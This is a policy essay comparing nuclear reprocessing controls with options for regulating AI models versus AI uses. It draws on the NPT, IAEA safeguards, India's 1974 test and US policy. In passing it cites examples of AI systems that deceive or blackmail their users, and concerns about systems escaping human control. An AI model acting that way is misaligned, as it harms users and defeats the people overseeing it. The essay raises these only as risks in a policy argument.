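Some researchers who compare AI with nuclear technology study the first years of the atomic age. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, examined how Soviet spies defeated the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it later. Others write about strategy between rival powers. One proposal adapts mutual assured destruction into a scheme in which states deter each other from seizing a lead in superintelligence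 by threatening the infrastructure needed to build it. A large group considers international institutions, often with the IAEA as the model. The newest group writes about domestic safety rules, and borrows from the licensing of nuclear plants the principle that a developer must show that risks are below a set limit. The choice between regulating an activity and regulating its uses is not one of these categories.

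She names Klyman and Piliero among the critics, and replies that learning why a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself useful. Studies of a possible "IAEA for AI" repeatedly found that software is hard to monitor, which led several researchers to ask whether inspectors could monitor chips. Vaynman and Volpe's work also fits her point. They had to compare nuclear technology with drones and satellites to see that its isolation had made inspection tolerable.

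Hatz's review is weaker evidence that the comparison does more good than harm. She included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations, so most of the writers in her sample had already decided that the analogy was worth using. Such a sample can show how people use the analogy but not how often it misleads them. It can also mislead sceptics, as when Klyman and Piliero got reprocessing wrong while arguing that AI was different.

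Her reply is persuasive when applied to reprocessing, though. The difference in what people would lose under a ban suggests testing proposed AI rules by whether ordinary users could do without the thing forbidden. A law against training general-purpose models fails this test badly. A law that barred developers from publishing the weights of a few especially dangerous models, but allowed hosted access, would come much closer to Ford's 1976 offer of reactor fuel without the separation plant. Researchers and firms that need to alter those models themselves would no longer be able to, but the tutoring service and the translator could keep operating.

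## The case for regulating uses rather than models

Rules about uses would leave the translator and the tutoring service alone, because such rules don't take models away from anyone. A law against discrimination in hiring covers an employer whether they sort CVs with a general-purpose model or a spreadsheet. Supporters of such rules agree with Boine and Rolnick that a general-purpose model has no purpose of its own, but they think the law should start with the purposes of the people who use it.

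A rule about use can depend on what the employer did rather than on the provider's declaration. An investigator can check what the employer did afterwards against the list of people interviewed.

### Why generality might favour rules on use

Jennifer Wang, Andrew Selbst and colleagues argue for this approach in detail in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. Each use of a model raises its own concern. A model may discriminate when it screens job applicants, produce unsuitable material when it writes a children's story, invent facts or leak client secrets when it drafts a contract, and introduce security flaws when it writes a program. A rule for the model has to cover all these uses, so it leaves out what makes each one risky and can refer only to technical features, such as the model's size or the computing used to train it. Wang and colleagues expect such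 rules to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, compare a model that writes a humorous birthday poem with one that gives mental health advice. The two models may be technically almost the same, but bad advice can do much more harm than a bad poem. They would therefore have the developer test the base model against standard benchmarks, and have the firm that adapts it test the result in the setting where people will use it.

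A narrow tool is also easier to test. An evaluator can set aside past cases with known outcomes, run the tool on them and count its errors. There is no comparable set of cases for a general-purpose model, so evaluators give it exam-like questions. Wang and colleagues consider these a weak guide to how the model will handle real work after a firm has adapted it. A commentary in Fortune (2026) adds that nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool created after a regulator certified the system. It recommends continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on the rules for driving and practising medicine. The comparison supports the case less than it seems to, because governments make drivers and doctors pass examinations before they start.

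The European Commission began from the same idea. Its 2021 proposal deliberately focused on how people use AI, according to Uuk's *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (2026). After ChatGPT appeared, the negotiators had to decide what to do about the underlying models. In November 2023, Italy, France and Germany argued in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, that the risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". They proposed codes of conduct for developers of foundation models, another name for general-purpose models, with no penalties at first. Although they located the risk in uses, they still wanted every developer to publish a "model card" describing each model's abilities, limits and security tests. The final Act went further and gave model providers binding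 duties.

The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends that Congress rely on existing regulators who know their subjects and create no new body to make rules for AI. Horowitz and Kahn also prefer sector-specific rules. Under the White House's proposal, states could still enforce general laws against fraud, but they could not penalise a developer for someone else's illegal use of its model.

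A good argument for regulating uses is that existing regulators already have much of the expertise they need. An aviation regulator knows how aircraft fail and would have to learn only what AI changes. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about copyright and biological weapons, two fields whose specialists have developed different doctrines and tolerate different amounts of risk. A single AI regulator would need to know both fields or find people who do.

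### Measures of danger, and the cost of avoiding them

Rules on models need a way to identify the dangerous ones. They usually use training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used in training. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill aimed at catastrophic harm, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains how quickly this approach began to fail. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before it answers and does better with more time. A smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the threshold but could beat many of the most advanced models at mathematics and coding.

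The EU has the same difficulty, since it presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who trace the origins of legal definitions of AI, warn that developers may adjust their models to stay below the threshold without making them safer. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that any such threshold would miss some harm, because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much damage as a large one.

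Wang and colleagues describe a precedent from farming. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those altered with recombinant DNA technology. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to get commercially useful genetic changes. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the ones the law was written for.

All of this is evidence against particular measures. A regulator could instead test for the dangerous ability itself, such as skill at breaking into well-defended networks. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring them under the rules. They suggest applying the rules based on spending, for example to developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research. Legislators can follow a company's budget more easily than its technology, and a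 large developer could not escape the rules by declining to run a test.

They also dispute the claim that rules on use are the lighter option. HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that materially affected people's access to jobs, loans and other services. It covered developers, distributors and business users above a certain size. Ball and Ramakrishnan read its definition of a decision as so broad that an employer might have needed a risk plan and an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, since the site's algorithm chooses who sees it. Better drafting could have fixed this, but the basic burden would have remained, because a rule about use has to reach everyone who uses the technology in the regulated way.

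Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, says Britain regulates only the use of AI, and argues that several regulators end up solving the same problem in different ways. He would keep the rules on use and add a single regulator for the design of models. This seems sensible for faults that originate in the model, which a hospital and a bank would otherwise each have to find and manage separately.

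### Does the reprocessing argument prove too much?

The argument from reprocessing would also apply to computers, which can be used for fraud as well as for payroll. It would imply that governments should license the manufacture of computers, whatever use the maker declares, and also chemistry lessons, because some students could use what they learn to poison people. Governments do license power stations, but for reasons of safety and pollution, and they let customers use the electricity as they like.

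Defenders of use-based regulation compare AI with other tools. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investment firm with money in AI companies, observes in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that the law punishes a person who attacks somebody with a hammer but does not specially regulate making hammers. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2024), argues that if the makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams could make them. Wang and colleagues add that courts do not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people arrange by phone, largely because liability usually stops at harms the maker could foresee.

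Governments restrict nuclear fuel reprocessing but not hammers or kitchen knives because reprocessing can lead to far more severe harm. Severity doesn't explain why they leave chemistry teachers alone, since a trained chemist could contribute to a weapon that kills thousands of people. There must be another reason for treating reprocessing and chemistry teaching differently.

One difference is how much the activity contributes to the harm. A chemistry course leaves almost all the work of making a weapon undone, and a determined student could learn the same things from library books, whereas separated plutonium is the essential material of a nuclear weapon. The activities also differ in how soon harm could follow. A student takes years to become dangerous, during which teachers, employers and suppliers may notice something, but a government with a store of separated plutonium has already finished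 much of the slow work.

The number of holders also matters, because it affects how easily a government can enforce a rule, though not how dangerous the activity is. When there are few holders, the government can enforce the rule without supervising the whole population, and the cost falls on organisations able to bear it. Only a handful of countries still reprocess nuclear fuel, so a rule about reprocessing applies to few people, whereas chemistry teachers work in every town. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier of AI, whose systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In this respect AI is closer to reprocessing than to chemistry, at least until costs fall as Toner expects.

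By these standards, most general-purpose models belong with computers. They contribute little to any catastrophe, and in most cases people can punish the misuse or repair the harm afterwards. Mythos Preview is a harder case because it greatly shortens the time needed for an attack, and only a few companies could have built it when it appeared.

Wang and colleagues accept an exception of this kind. They would allow rules on the technology itself if three conditions hold:

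- rules on use are demonstrably impractical;
- the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology;
- the benefits of the rule outweigh its costs.

Proponents of regulating uses cite nuclear safety as one of their examples, and they suggest that AI's possible help with biological weapons may be similar. They therefore disagree with supporters of controlling models about far fewer models than the two sides' slogans imply.

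Wang and colleagues also want regulators to examine the whole "risk chain", the sequence of steps from an intention to a harm. For a biological attack, the chain runs from a malicious intention to an idea, then a digital genome, then a live organism, which somebody must grow, test and release. A regulator would ask what makes each step difficult, which existing rules rely on that difficulty, and whether AI removes it. A model that supplies missing knowledge could defeat a rule that works by keeping details out of scientific journals. A rule that restricts dangerous materials or licenses laboratories is more likely to remain effective, although Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find substitutes for the restricted materials.

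This method does not always favour regulating uses. A regulator who applied it to plutonium weapons would focus on the reprocessing plant, because nobody can make such a weapon without separating plutonium. For a biological attack, the best place to intervene may be the supplier of materials, and the model may matter less. A cyberattack has no laboratory step, so there are fewer places to intervene besides the model and the target's defences.

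### End-use controls in export law

Export rules for dual-use goods depend partly on purpose. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) covers goods, software and technology that have both civil and military uses. It begins with a list of items that a firm needs authorisation to export, whatever the buyer intends. The list has ten categories, including nuclear materials, lasers and marine equipment, according to EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the EU's summary of the law.

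The rules for goods that are not on the list depend on their end-use, meaning what the buyer will do with them. A firm that sells an ordinary, unlisted pump to a foreign dairy needs no authorisation under these rules. It does need authorisation to export the same pump if the authorities inform it that the pump may be meant for a chemical weapons programme. The same applies to goods that may be meant for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military goods that were exported illegally.

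The exporter's duties depend on what it knows. If the authorities have informed it of a forbidden use, it must seek authorisation. If it knows of such a use from its own dealings, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require authorisation. A member state may also require authorisation when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use. Similar rules apply to unlisted surveillance technology that a buyer may intend for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. For this technology, exporters are expected to make their own checks.

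A firm that applies for authorisation must name the end-user, the country and the end-use. Exporters must keep detailed records for five years, according to EUR-Lex. An individual authorisation covers one end-user and lasts up to two years. The EU grants a general authorisation in advance for exports of some goods to trusted destinations, such as Japan and Canada.

These controls suggest that a government can take account of purpose without relying only on what the buyer writes on a form. But they depend on an identifiable buyer, a seller who can still refuse, and officials who may have intelligence about the buyer. They also depend on a list of controlled goods, because exporters need permission for the goods governments consider most sensitive even if nobody suspects misuse. The end-use rules cover some of what the list leaves out.

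A company that sells hosted access to a model has some of these advantages. It can ask customers what they are doing and end their access. But an exporter may study one order for weeks, while an AI company with hundreds of millions of users has to respond to each request in moments. Anthropic's withdrawal of its models in 2026, when it could not sort users by nationality, shows how much an export rule depends on knowing who the customer is.

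The developer of an open-weight model has no particular buyer to question. The Regulation counts making software available electronically to people outside the EU as an export, so it can apply without a physical shipment. However, *Double-edged tech*, from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, notes that the regime excludes software that is "generally available to the public", which seems to describe weights that anyone may download. The Centre also points out that nobody can yet verify remotely how a buyer is using advanced AI chips.

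### People who declare nothing

A person planning an attack will not describe it truthfully on a form, and may never fill one in. *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treats a milder version of this problem as a reason to regulate uses. It argues that a model probably could not tell a customer who wants help with an honest review from a spammer, and it supports the US Federal Trade Commission's approach of pursuing fake reviews and leaving the makers of models alone. That works for reviews, because the Commission can punish the spammer later and the damage is modest. But a rule on use acts only once the model's ability is available, so if a model cannot tell a security engineer from an attacker, punishment may come after a hospital has lost its records.

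Some dangers may not involve a malicious user. The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* objects that regulating AI industry by industry misses systems that escape human control, as well as misuse that cuts across industries. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a system that deceives or blackmails its users. Such a tendency would probably arise in training, where users could not see or correct it, and a rule about how they use the system would put the duty on the people being harmed.

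The Trump administration moved some way towards this view in 2026. In June, three months after the White House recommended relying on existing regulators, the president signed an order on advanced AI and security. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, attributes the change to models, including Mythos, that could find and exploit serious software flaws on their own. Under the order, developers of the most advanced models can give the government a short period to review them before release. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency will also administer classified benchmarks. Officials who preferred to regulate uses had decided that they needed to know what some models could do before anybody used them. However, the arrangement is voluntary, and Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity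 Defenses* notes that the order expressly disclaims any authority to license models.

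## Does nuclear control really disregard stated purpose?

Governments do not fully disregard stated purpose when they control reprocessing, though people who cite it as a precedent for controlling AI models regardless of declared use assume they do. The consultants of 1946 and President Ford recommended controls close to that, but governments took only part of their advice. The main law on the subject, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, lets a country without nuclear weapons separate plutonium if it promises not to make explosives and allows inspectors to check.

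### The treaty

The treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Under Article II, every other member promises not to make or acquire "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

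The word "reprocessing" does not appear in the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, available from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Governments have argued about whether the right in Article IV covers reprocessing, but no article forbids it. A country without nuclear weapons could build a plant like La Hague, stockpile separated plutonium and still comply with the treaty, provided that it made no nuclear explosives and accepted inspection.

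The drafters did disregard purpose for nuclear explosives. A charge built to dig a canal is hard to tell from a bomb, so Article II denies it to countries without nuclear weapons, even for peaceful use. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states would make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to the others at a price that excluded research and development costs. Nobody had to judge whether a government that said it wanted a canal was sincere. The drafters could have treated separated plutonium the same way, with a few countries separating it and the rest buying the fuel, but they let countries have it for peaceful purposes.

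### What inspectors check

Article III requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities, to prevent "diversion of nuclear energy from peaceful uses" to weapons or other nuclear explosives. Each government declares its nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors check the declaration.

This declaration is more demanding than the statement of purpose in a heart monitor's manual because it includes quantities. As the physicist James Acton explains in a 2016 chapter for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, inspectors check it by taking inventories, verifying transfers in and out, and looking for a discrepancy. This works because the amount of plutonium or uranium hardly changes except inside a reactor, so whatever enters a plant must either leave it or still be there. Inspectors can therefore establish whether the material is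 still where a peaceful programme would keep it, though not what a minister intends to do in ten years.

Inspectors also cannot stop a government that decides to use its plutonium for a weapon. Acton repeats a common comparison of safeguards to burglar alarms rather than door locks. Safeguards deter a government only if it expects them to expose it and other governments to punish it. He traces much of the complexity of non-proliferation to the effort to let countries have sensitive technology while restricting what they use it for, which is nearly the opposite of ignoring purpose.

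The treaty also allows for the change of mind that worried Ford. Under Article X, a member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea did so in 2003, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes in comparing possible models for governing AI, including the IAEA. A government could separate plutonium for electricity in good faith, withdraw lawfully after a crisis, and still have the plutonium.

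Inspection also differs by country. The five nuclear-weapon states offer facilities for inspection voluntarily, and their agreements allow them to withdraw material from it. For 2024, the IAEA concluded that the material in selected facilities in these states had stayed in peaceful use "or had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, accept inspection only of particular facilities and items.

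### Eight kilograms

Inspectors need to know how large a discrepancy matters. For plutonium, the IAEA uses a "significant quantity" of eight kilograms, roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The IAEA uses this figure to plan how often to inspect each kind of plant, and Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading it as the minimum needed for a weapon. If the agency halved the figure, inspectors would have to visit about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money.

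Eight kilograms is a small fraction of a large plant's annual output. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho, which has not yet begun commercial operation, could separate about nine tonnes of plutonium a year from 800 tonnes of used fuel. If 1% of that plutonium went missing, the loss would be 90 kilograms a year, or about eleven significant quantities. WISE International, which campaigns against nuclear power, estimates that a 1% loss would be enough for a weapon every four to six weeks, and says the IAEA would struggle to distinguish it from routine accounting errors.

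The 1% is WISE's assumption, and no inspector has measured it at Rokkasho. In January 2003, according to the newspaper Dawn, a Japanese official said that Japan's older, smaller plant at Tokai had extracted 6,890 kilograms of plutonium since 1977. That was 206 kilograms, or about 3%, less than the original estimate of what the used fuel contained. The official blamed mostly poor measurement and miscalculation. The gap averaged about eight kilograms a year over the plant's life.

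Plutonium is hard to account for even if nobody suspects Japan of hiding any, because measurement errors grow with the amount measured while the amount needed for a weapon stays the same. At a plant that separates 100 kilograms a year, a 1% error is one kilogram, and inspectors could be fairly confident that nobody had taken enough for a weapon. CNIC's *Data*, a Japanese campaign group's review of the country's plutonium accounts, adds that discrepancies smaller than a "significant quantity" (roughly the amount needed for a weapon) can add up to more than that over several years.

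Acton notes that safeguards now go well beyond accounting, and Japanese officials told the Carnegie Endowment (2004) that they were planning Rokkasho in close cooperation with the IAEA and with new and better safeguards. These measures can make a hidden loss less likely, but they do not make the accounts exact. Acton concludes that inspectors can offer statistical confidence but never certainty. A promise of peaceful use therefore becomes harder to verify as a plant gets bigger, which is a good reason to worry about large reprocessing plants even in countries with honest governments.

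### India's peaceful explosion

India's case was different because the IAEA was not inspecting the reactor that produced the plutonium. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States supplied heavy water to run it. India promised both governments that it would use what they supplied for peaceful purposes. It then built its own separation plant at Trombay, near Mumbai, and extracted plutonium from the reactor's used fuel. On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists used that plutonium to set off an underground explosion in the Rajasthan desert, and the government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

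The Congressional Research Service describes the plutonium as diverted from India's nuclear power programme. But CIRUS generated no electricity, so the case is better evidence about promises of peaceful use than about power stations. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its agreements with Canada and the United States did not explicitly say that "peaceful" excluded explosions. Both superpowers were still promoting peaceful nuclear explosions, so Indian officials could argue that they had kept their word. Canada had warned India that an explosion would make it reconsider their nuclear cooperation, and it suspended that cooperation after the test. In 1997 Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, acknowledged that the device had been a bomb.

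An inspector at the test site in 1974 could not have determined whether the explosion was peaceful, because a device for moving earth and a device for destroying a city would have been much the same. Exporting governments responded partly by changing the promise they required from buyers. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023), a buyer must give formal assurances "explicitly excluding uses which would result in any nuclear explosive device". This is still a rule about use, but it forbids a result that others can observe, so a government that causes an explosion can no longer defend itself by claiming a peaceful purpose. A rule for AI could also forbid a specific result, such as helping someone break into a hospital's network, rather than rely on the provider's description of its model.

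### Restraint on the technology itself

The exporters also began to hold back the technology. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed by exporting governments after the Indian test, agreed on its first guidelines in 1977. According to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*, these already covered reprocessing and enrichment technology. A later version, the IAEA's *INFCIRC/254/Rev.6/Part 1* (May 2003), was still brief on the subject. Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive facilities and should encourage buyers to accept an alternative to a purely national plant.

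By 2023 the exporters had added a list of minimum conditions. A country that wants to buy a reprocessing plant must:

- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply with it fully;
- have no serious unresolved breach of its safeguards agreement;
- follow the group's guidelines and run effective export controls of its own;
- guarantee to the supplier that it will not use the plant for explosives, and accept safeguards "in perpetuity";
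- protect the plant physically to an agreed standard;
- accept international safety standards.

The supplier should also make sure that the plant is "intended for peaceful purposes only". These are the strictest international rules on selling reprocessing technology, and they still require officials to ask about purpose and look closely at the buyer's past conduct. Under an older edition of the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology*, which cover ordinary industrial goods with nuclear uses, officials are likewise to consider whether the goods will go to a reprocessing or enrichment plant, whether the government's policies and actions support non-proliferation, and whether the buyer has ever bought in secret or misused an earlier purchase.

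The demand for permanent safeguards partly addresses the right to withdraw from the treaty under Article X. A buyer whose agreement with the IAEA ends must accept a new one that covers the goods it received. If the IAEA can no longer inspect them, the two governments should arrange their own checks, and a buyer that refuses should let the supplier take the goods back. A government that has just left the treaty to build a bomb is unlikely to hand over its plutonium plant, but its refusal would break a commitment that still applied after it withdrew.

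The guidelines are not a treaty, and member governments apply them through their own export laws. In 2008, after a long American campaign, the group made a large exception for India, exempting it from the condition that buyers accept inspection of all their nuclear activities. Two years later the United States agreed on terms under which India could reprocess American-supplied fuel. India had not given up its weapons or joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by then Washington regarded it as a strategic partner.

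### American policy after Ford

President Ford's statement of October 1976 left open whether to stop reprocessing "in certain countries, or perhaps anywhere", according to an account published by PBS. President Carter answered on 7 April 1977, in a statement printed in the White House's *Presidential Documents* (1977). He deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely, refused federal money or encouragement for a large plant that a private company was building at Barnwell, South Carolina, and continued the embargo on exports of reprocessing and enrichment technology. To make this easier for other countries to accept, he promised to produce more enriched uranium and proposed guaranteed deliveries of reactor fuel.

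Carter stopped only civil reprocessing, though his decision looks like a clear case of disregarding stated purpose. Nobody suspected the owners of Barnwell of wanting a bomb, and their government already had thousands. Carter wanted to show other countries that a nuclear power industry could manage without plutonium. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (2008), reprocessing for American weapons continued until the Soviet Union collapsed. For about fifteen years, the United States therefore separated plutonium for bombs while discouraging its own companies from separating it for electricity. The treaty does the reverse for countries without nuclear weapons, allowing them to separate plutonium for electricity but not for bombs.

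In 1992 President George H. W. Bush ended the production of plutonium for weapons. He also refused to let a New York electricity authority send a closed reactor's barely used fuel to France for reprocessing, although neither the authority nor France posed an obvious proliferation risk. In 1993 President Clinton declared that the United States did not reprocess plutonium "for either nuclear power or nuclear explosive purposes". This was closer to a rule on the process than anything Carter had done. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Energy Department still reprocessed some used fuel at defence sites to manage it.

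American policy towards other countries depended more on who they were. A 1978 law allowed nuclear exports only to countries that gave the United States the right to approve any reprocessing of the exported fuel. The members of Euratom, the European Community's nuclear body, had not agreed to this. Carter exempted them by executive order in 1980, and later presidents extended the exemption fifteen times, until the end of 1995. A new agreement took effect in 1996, although some members of Congress objected that it still did not give the United States a proper right of approval.

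President Reagan lifted the domestic ban on reprocessing in 1981, but Barnwell's owner still abandoned the project that year because it had concluded that reprocessing was not commercially practical. Reagan's policy mattered more abroad. In 1982, according to PBS, he allowed the Euratom countries and Japan to get approval for an entire reprocessing programme instead of applying case by case. Clinton generally discouraged the civil use of plutonium but kept the existing American commitments to Western Europe and Japan.

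George W. Bush tried to formalize the division between trusted and less trusted countries. Under his Global Nuclear Energy Partnership of 2006, countries that already had the technology would supply fuel to the rest, take it back after use and reprocess it themselves. The customers would give up enrichment and reprocessing. A House committee soon complained that too many partners wanted to be suppliers and that the administration had given in to them. President Obama ended the domestic part of the plan in 2009.

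### Why Japan could reprocess and South Korea could not

South Korea found Japan's privileges especially hard to accept because it had wanted a reprocessing plant too. In the summer of 1975 it was planning to buy one from France. Memoranda summarised in the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* record that American officials were worried by South Korea's apparent intention to develop nuclear weapons. Staff in the agencies concerned agreed that the United States should persuade it to "abandon" the purchase, and American and Canadian diplomats raised the matter with Seoul. South Korea dropped the plan early in 1976.

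South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975, and Japan did so in June 1976. If a formal promise of peaceful use had been decisive, South Korea would have had the better claim in the summer of 1975. The reprocessing method doesn't explain the difference either, since Japan was building its Tokai plant with French technology.

American officials distrusted the South Korean government's plans for the plutonium. South Korea faced an armed enemy across its northern border and feared that American troops would leave, so it had reason to want a bomb. Taiwan was in a similar position, with a hostile China across the strait and an American government moving towards recognising Beijing. Under American pressure, Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up reprocessing, but it continued secret work towards a weapon until the late 1980s, when one of its nuclear scientists informed the United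 States, which forced it to stop.

Japan could give a more convincing civil reason for its plant. It had little fuel of its own, and its officials told the Carnegie Endowment that Japan had always planned to reprocess, citing the oil shock of the 1970s and the embargo it had faced in the Second World War. It also had a large nuclear industry and a public strongly opposed to nuclear weapons. It helped that Tokai was almost ready to start when Carter announced his policy, and after months of argument his administration let it run under agreed conditions. Japan also agreed to store plutonium only as an oxide mixed with uranium.

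None of this answers Ford's argument that even a sincere government may change its mind. American officials accepted that risk for Japan but not for South Korea or Taiwan. Evidence about the three governments' intentions gave grounds for this distinction, and the later discovery in Taiwan suggests that the officials were right to worry. But they were predicting how particular governments would behave, and a rule on the process is supposed to make such predictions unnecessary.

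### The position in late 2026

The United States has since moved away from its old restraint. In 2023 the National Academies recommended that the country keep planning to bury used fuel whole. In January 2025 the Congressional Research Service reported that the country still had no commercial reprocessing, and that the nuclear regulator had stopped work on special rules for it because so few companies were interested. But in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to recommend a national policy on recycling used fuel, and told the Energy Department to offer surplus weapons plutonium to industry instead of diluting most of it for burial.

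Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* that the department had selected five companies for the plutonium programme by May 2026. The department expects the programme to help them attract private investment and to encourage American recycling technology. Ted Garrish, an assistant energy secretary, has called used fuel an "immense, untapped energy resource". Critics told Kovac that the plan makes little economic sense because no operating American reactor is built to run on plutonium fuel. Scott Roecker of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative pointed out that getting enough material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, and that the United States has probably spent billions of dollars removing such material from countries that did not need it. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear engineering at New York University,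 doubted that start-ups could store plutonium properly.

This plutonium is moving from a weapons stockpile to civil use, the opposite of the change Ford feared. No new country gains a bomb if an American company receives it. The risks are theft and the example it sets. American officials will find it harder to persuade other governments to do without plutonium fuel while their own government supplies it, a concern the Congressional Research Service had already described in relation to American reprocessing.

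The United States has softened towards South Korea as well. In November 2025, after President Trump had met President Lee Jae Myung, the two governments published a joint fact sheet in which the United States supported a process that would lead to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and the countries' existing nuclear agreement. The United States did not consent to a particular plant, but this support is far from its position in 1975. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. Those would be military vessels, but Article II prohibits only explosives, so running them on nuclear power would not break it.

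Russia plans to reprocess on a larger scale. In June 2026 its state nuclear corporation, Rosatom, announced studies for a plant that would initially treat 400 tonnes of used fuel a year, a little under half of what La Hague treated in 2025. World Nuclear News' *Russia planning 'high-capacity' nuclear fuel reprocessing plant* (2026) reported that a decision was due by the end of the year, that Rosatom hoped to reach the initial capacity within a decade, and that the design would allow for later expansion. Rosatom intends to serve foreign customers, including countries where it builds reactors. If these countries sent their fuel to Russia instead of building their own plants, fewer countries would separate plutonium, much as Bush's partnership intended. The customers would also depend on the Russian government, which many of them may not trust.

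### Purpose, process and holder

Nuclear control considers both purpose and process, and purpose matters much more than the argument from reprocessing implies. The basic legal test for a country without nuclear weapons is whether it keeps its nuclear material out of explosives. The process matters mainly as a reason for extra caution, because a large reprocessing plant puts weapons material within a government's reach and makes that material harder to account for reliably. When governments disagree about who may have such a plant, the outcome often depends on how much they trust the country that would hold it. Trust explains why Japan and South Korea received different answers about the same technology in the 1970s, and why India could obtain in 2008 what the rules still denied to others.

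Someone who wants to control AI models regardless of their declared use could reply that this mixture was a poor compromise. India's test and the Rokkasho arithmetic both show what can go wrong when a government's promise is the main protection. That is a fair criticism of the nuclear system, but anyone who makes it gives up the claim that the system already works by ignoring purpose. Von Hippel and Takubo are campaigning for a ban on separating plutonium for any purpose because no such ban exists. The closest measures have been two narrower ones, the treaty's rule on explosives and the American government's restraint over its own reprocessing after 1993, which it is now abandoning.

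An AI regulator that followed actual nuclear practice would ask about the developer as well as the model, including whether the company has kept its promises, can protect the weights from theft, and will let outsiders check. A regulator could usefully put these questions to the few companies that build the most capable models. But judging who holds a technology can lead to favouritism. Article IV promises peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", yet South Korea has spent decades asking for permission that its neighbour already had. A government that allowed one company to train a dangerous model and refused another would need reasons that the second company could examine and challenge.

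## Can the harmful output be separated from the useful one?

The case for controlling an activity regardless of its declared use starts from the claim that the same step produces both the useful output and the harmful one. Better engineering might make that claim false. If a plant's plutonium worked in reactors but not in weapons, its owner wouldn't have to promise not to make weapons with it. Likewise, a model that could answer most people's questions but contained no information useful to a bioterrorist could be released to anyone. The purpose would be part of the design, as it is with a heart monitor, so a regulator could test the product instead of relying on the provider's account of its purpose. Nuclear scientists have pursued this idea since 1946 with little success. AI researchers started much later but have made more progress, at least in biology.

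### Plutonium for reactors only

The consultants of 1946 wanted countries to run some power reactors under licence. In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, they hoped to keep the fuel safe in national hands by denaturing it, which meant mixing in another material that would be very hard to remove. The fuel would still work in a reactor but would not readily make a bomb. Manufacturers denature industrial alcohol in a similar way to stop people drinking it.

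Secrecy rules kept the technical facts out of the published report, and the public misunderstood how much safety denaturing could offer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, called together some of its leading scientists. The State Department released their statement on 9 April 1946, twelve days after publishing the report. The twelve signatories included Oppenheimer, who had helped write the report, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium.

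The scientists still expected denaturing to "play a helpful part", but denied that controls "based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety". In some cases a country could still make a weapon from the treated material, though a much less effective one. A country could also reverse the treatment, which they thought would probably take one to three years, including the time to build the necessary plant. If the plant already existed, it would take only months, so they advised against counting on even a year without good reason to believe that no such plant existed. Denaturing could therefore delay a country from making a weapon, but inspectors would still have to look for hidden plants to know how long the delay would be.

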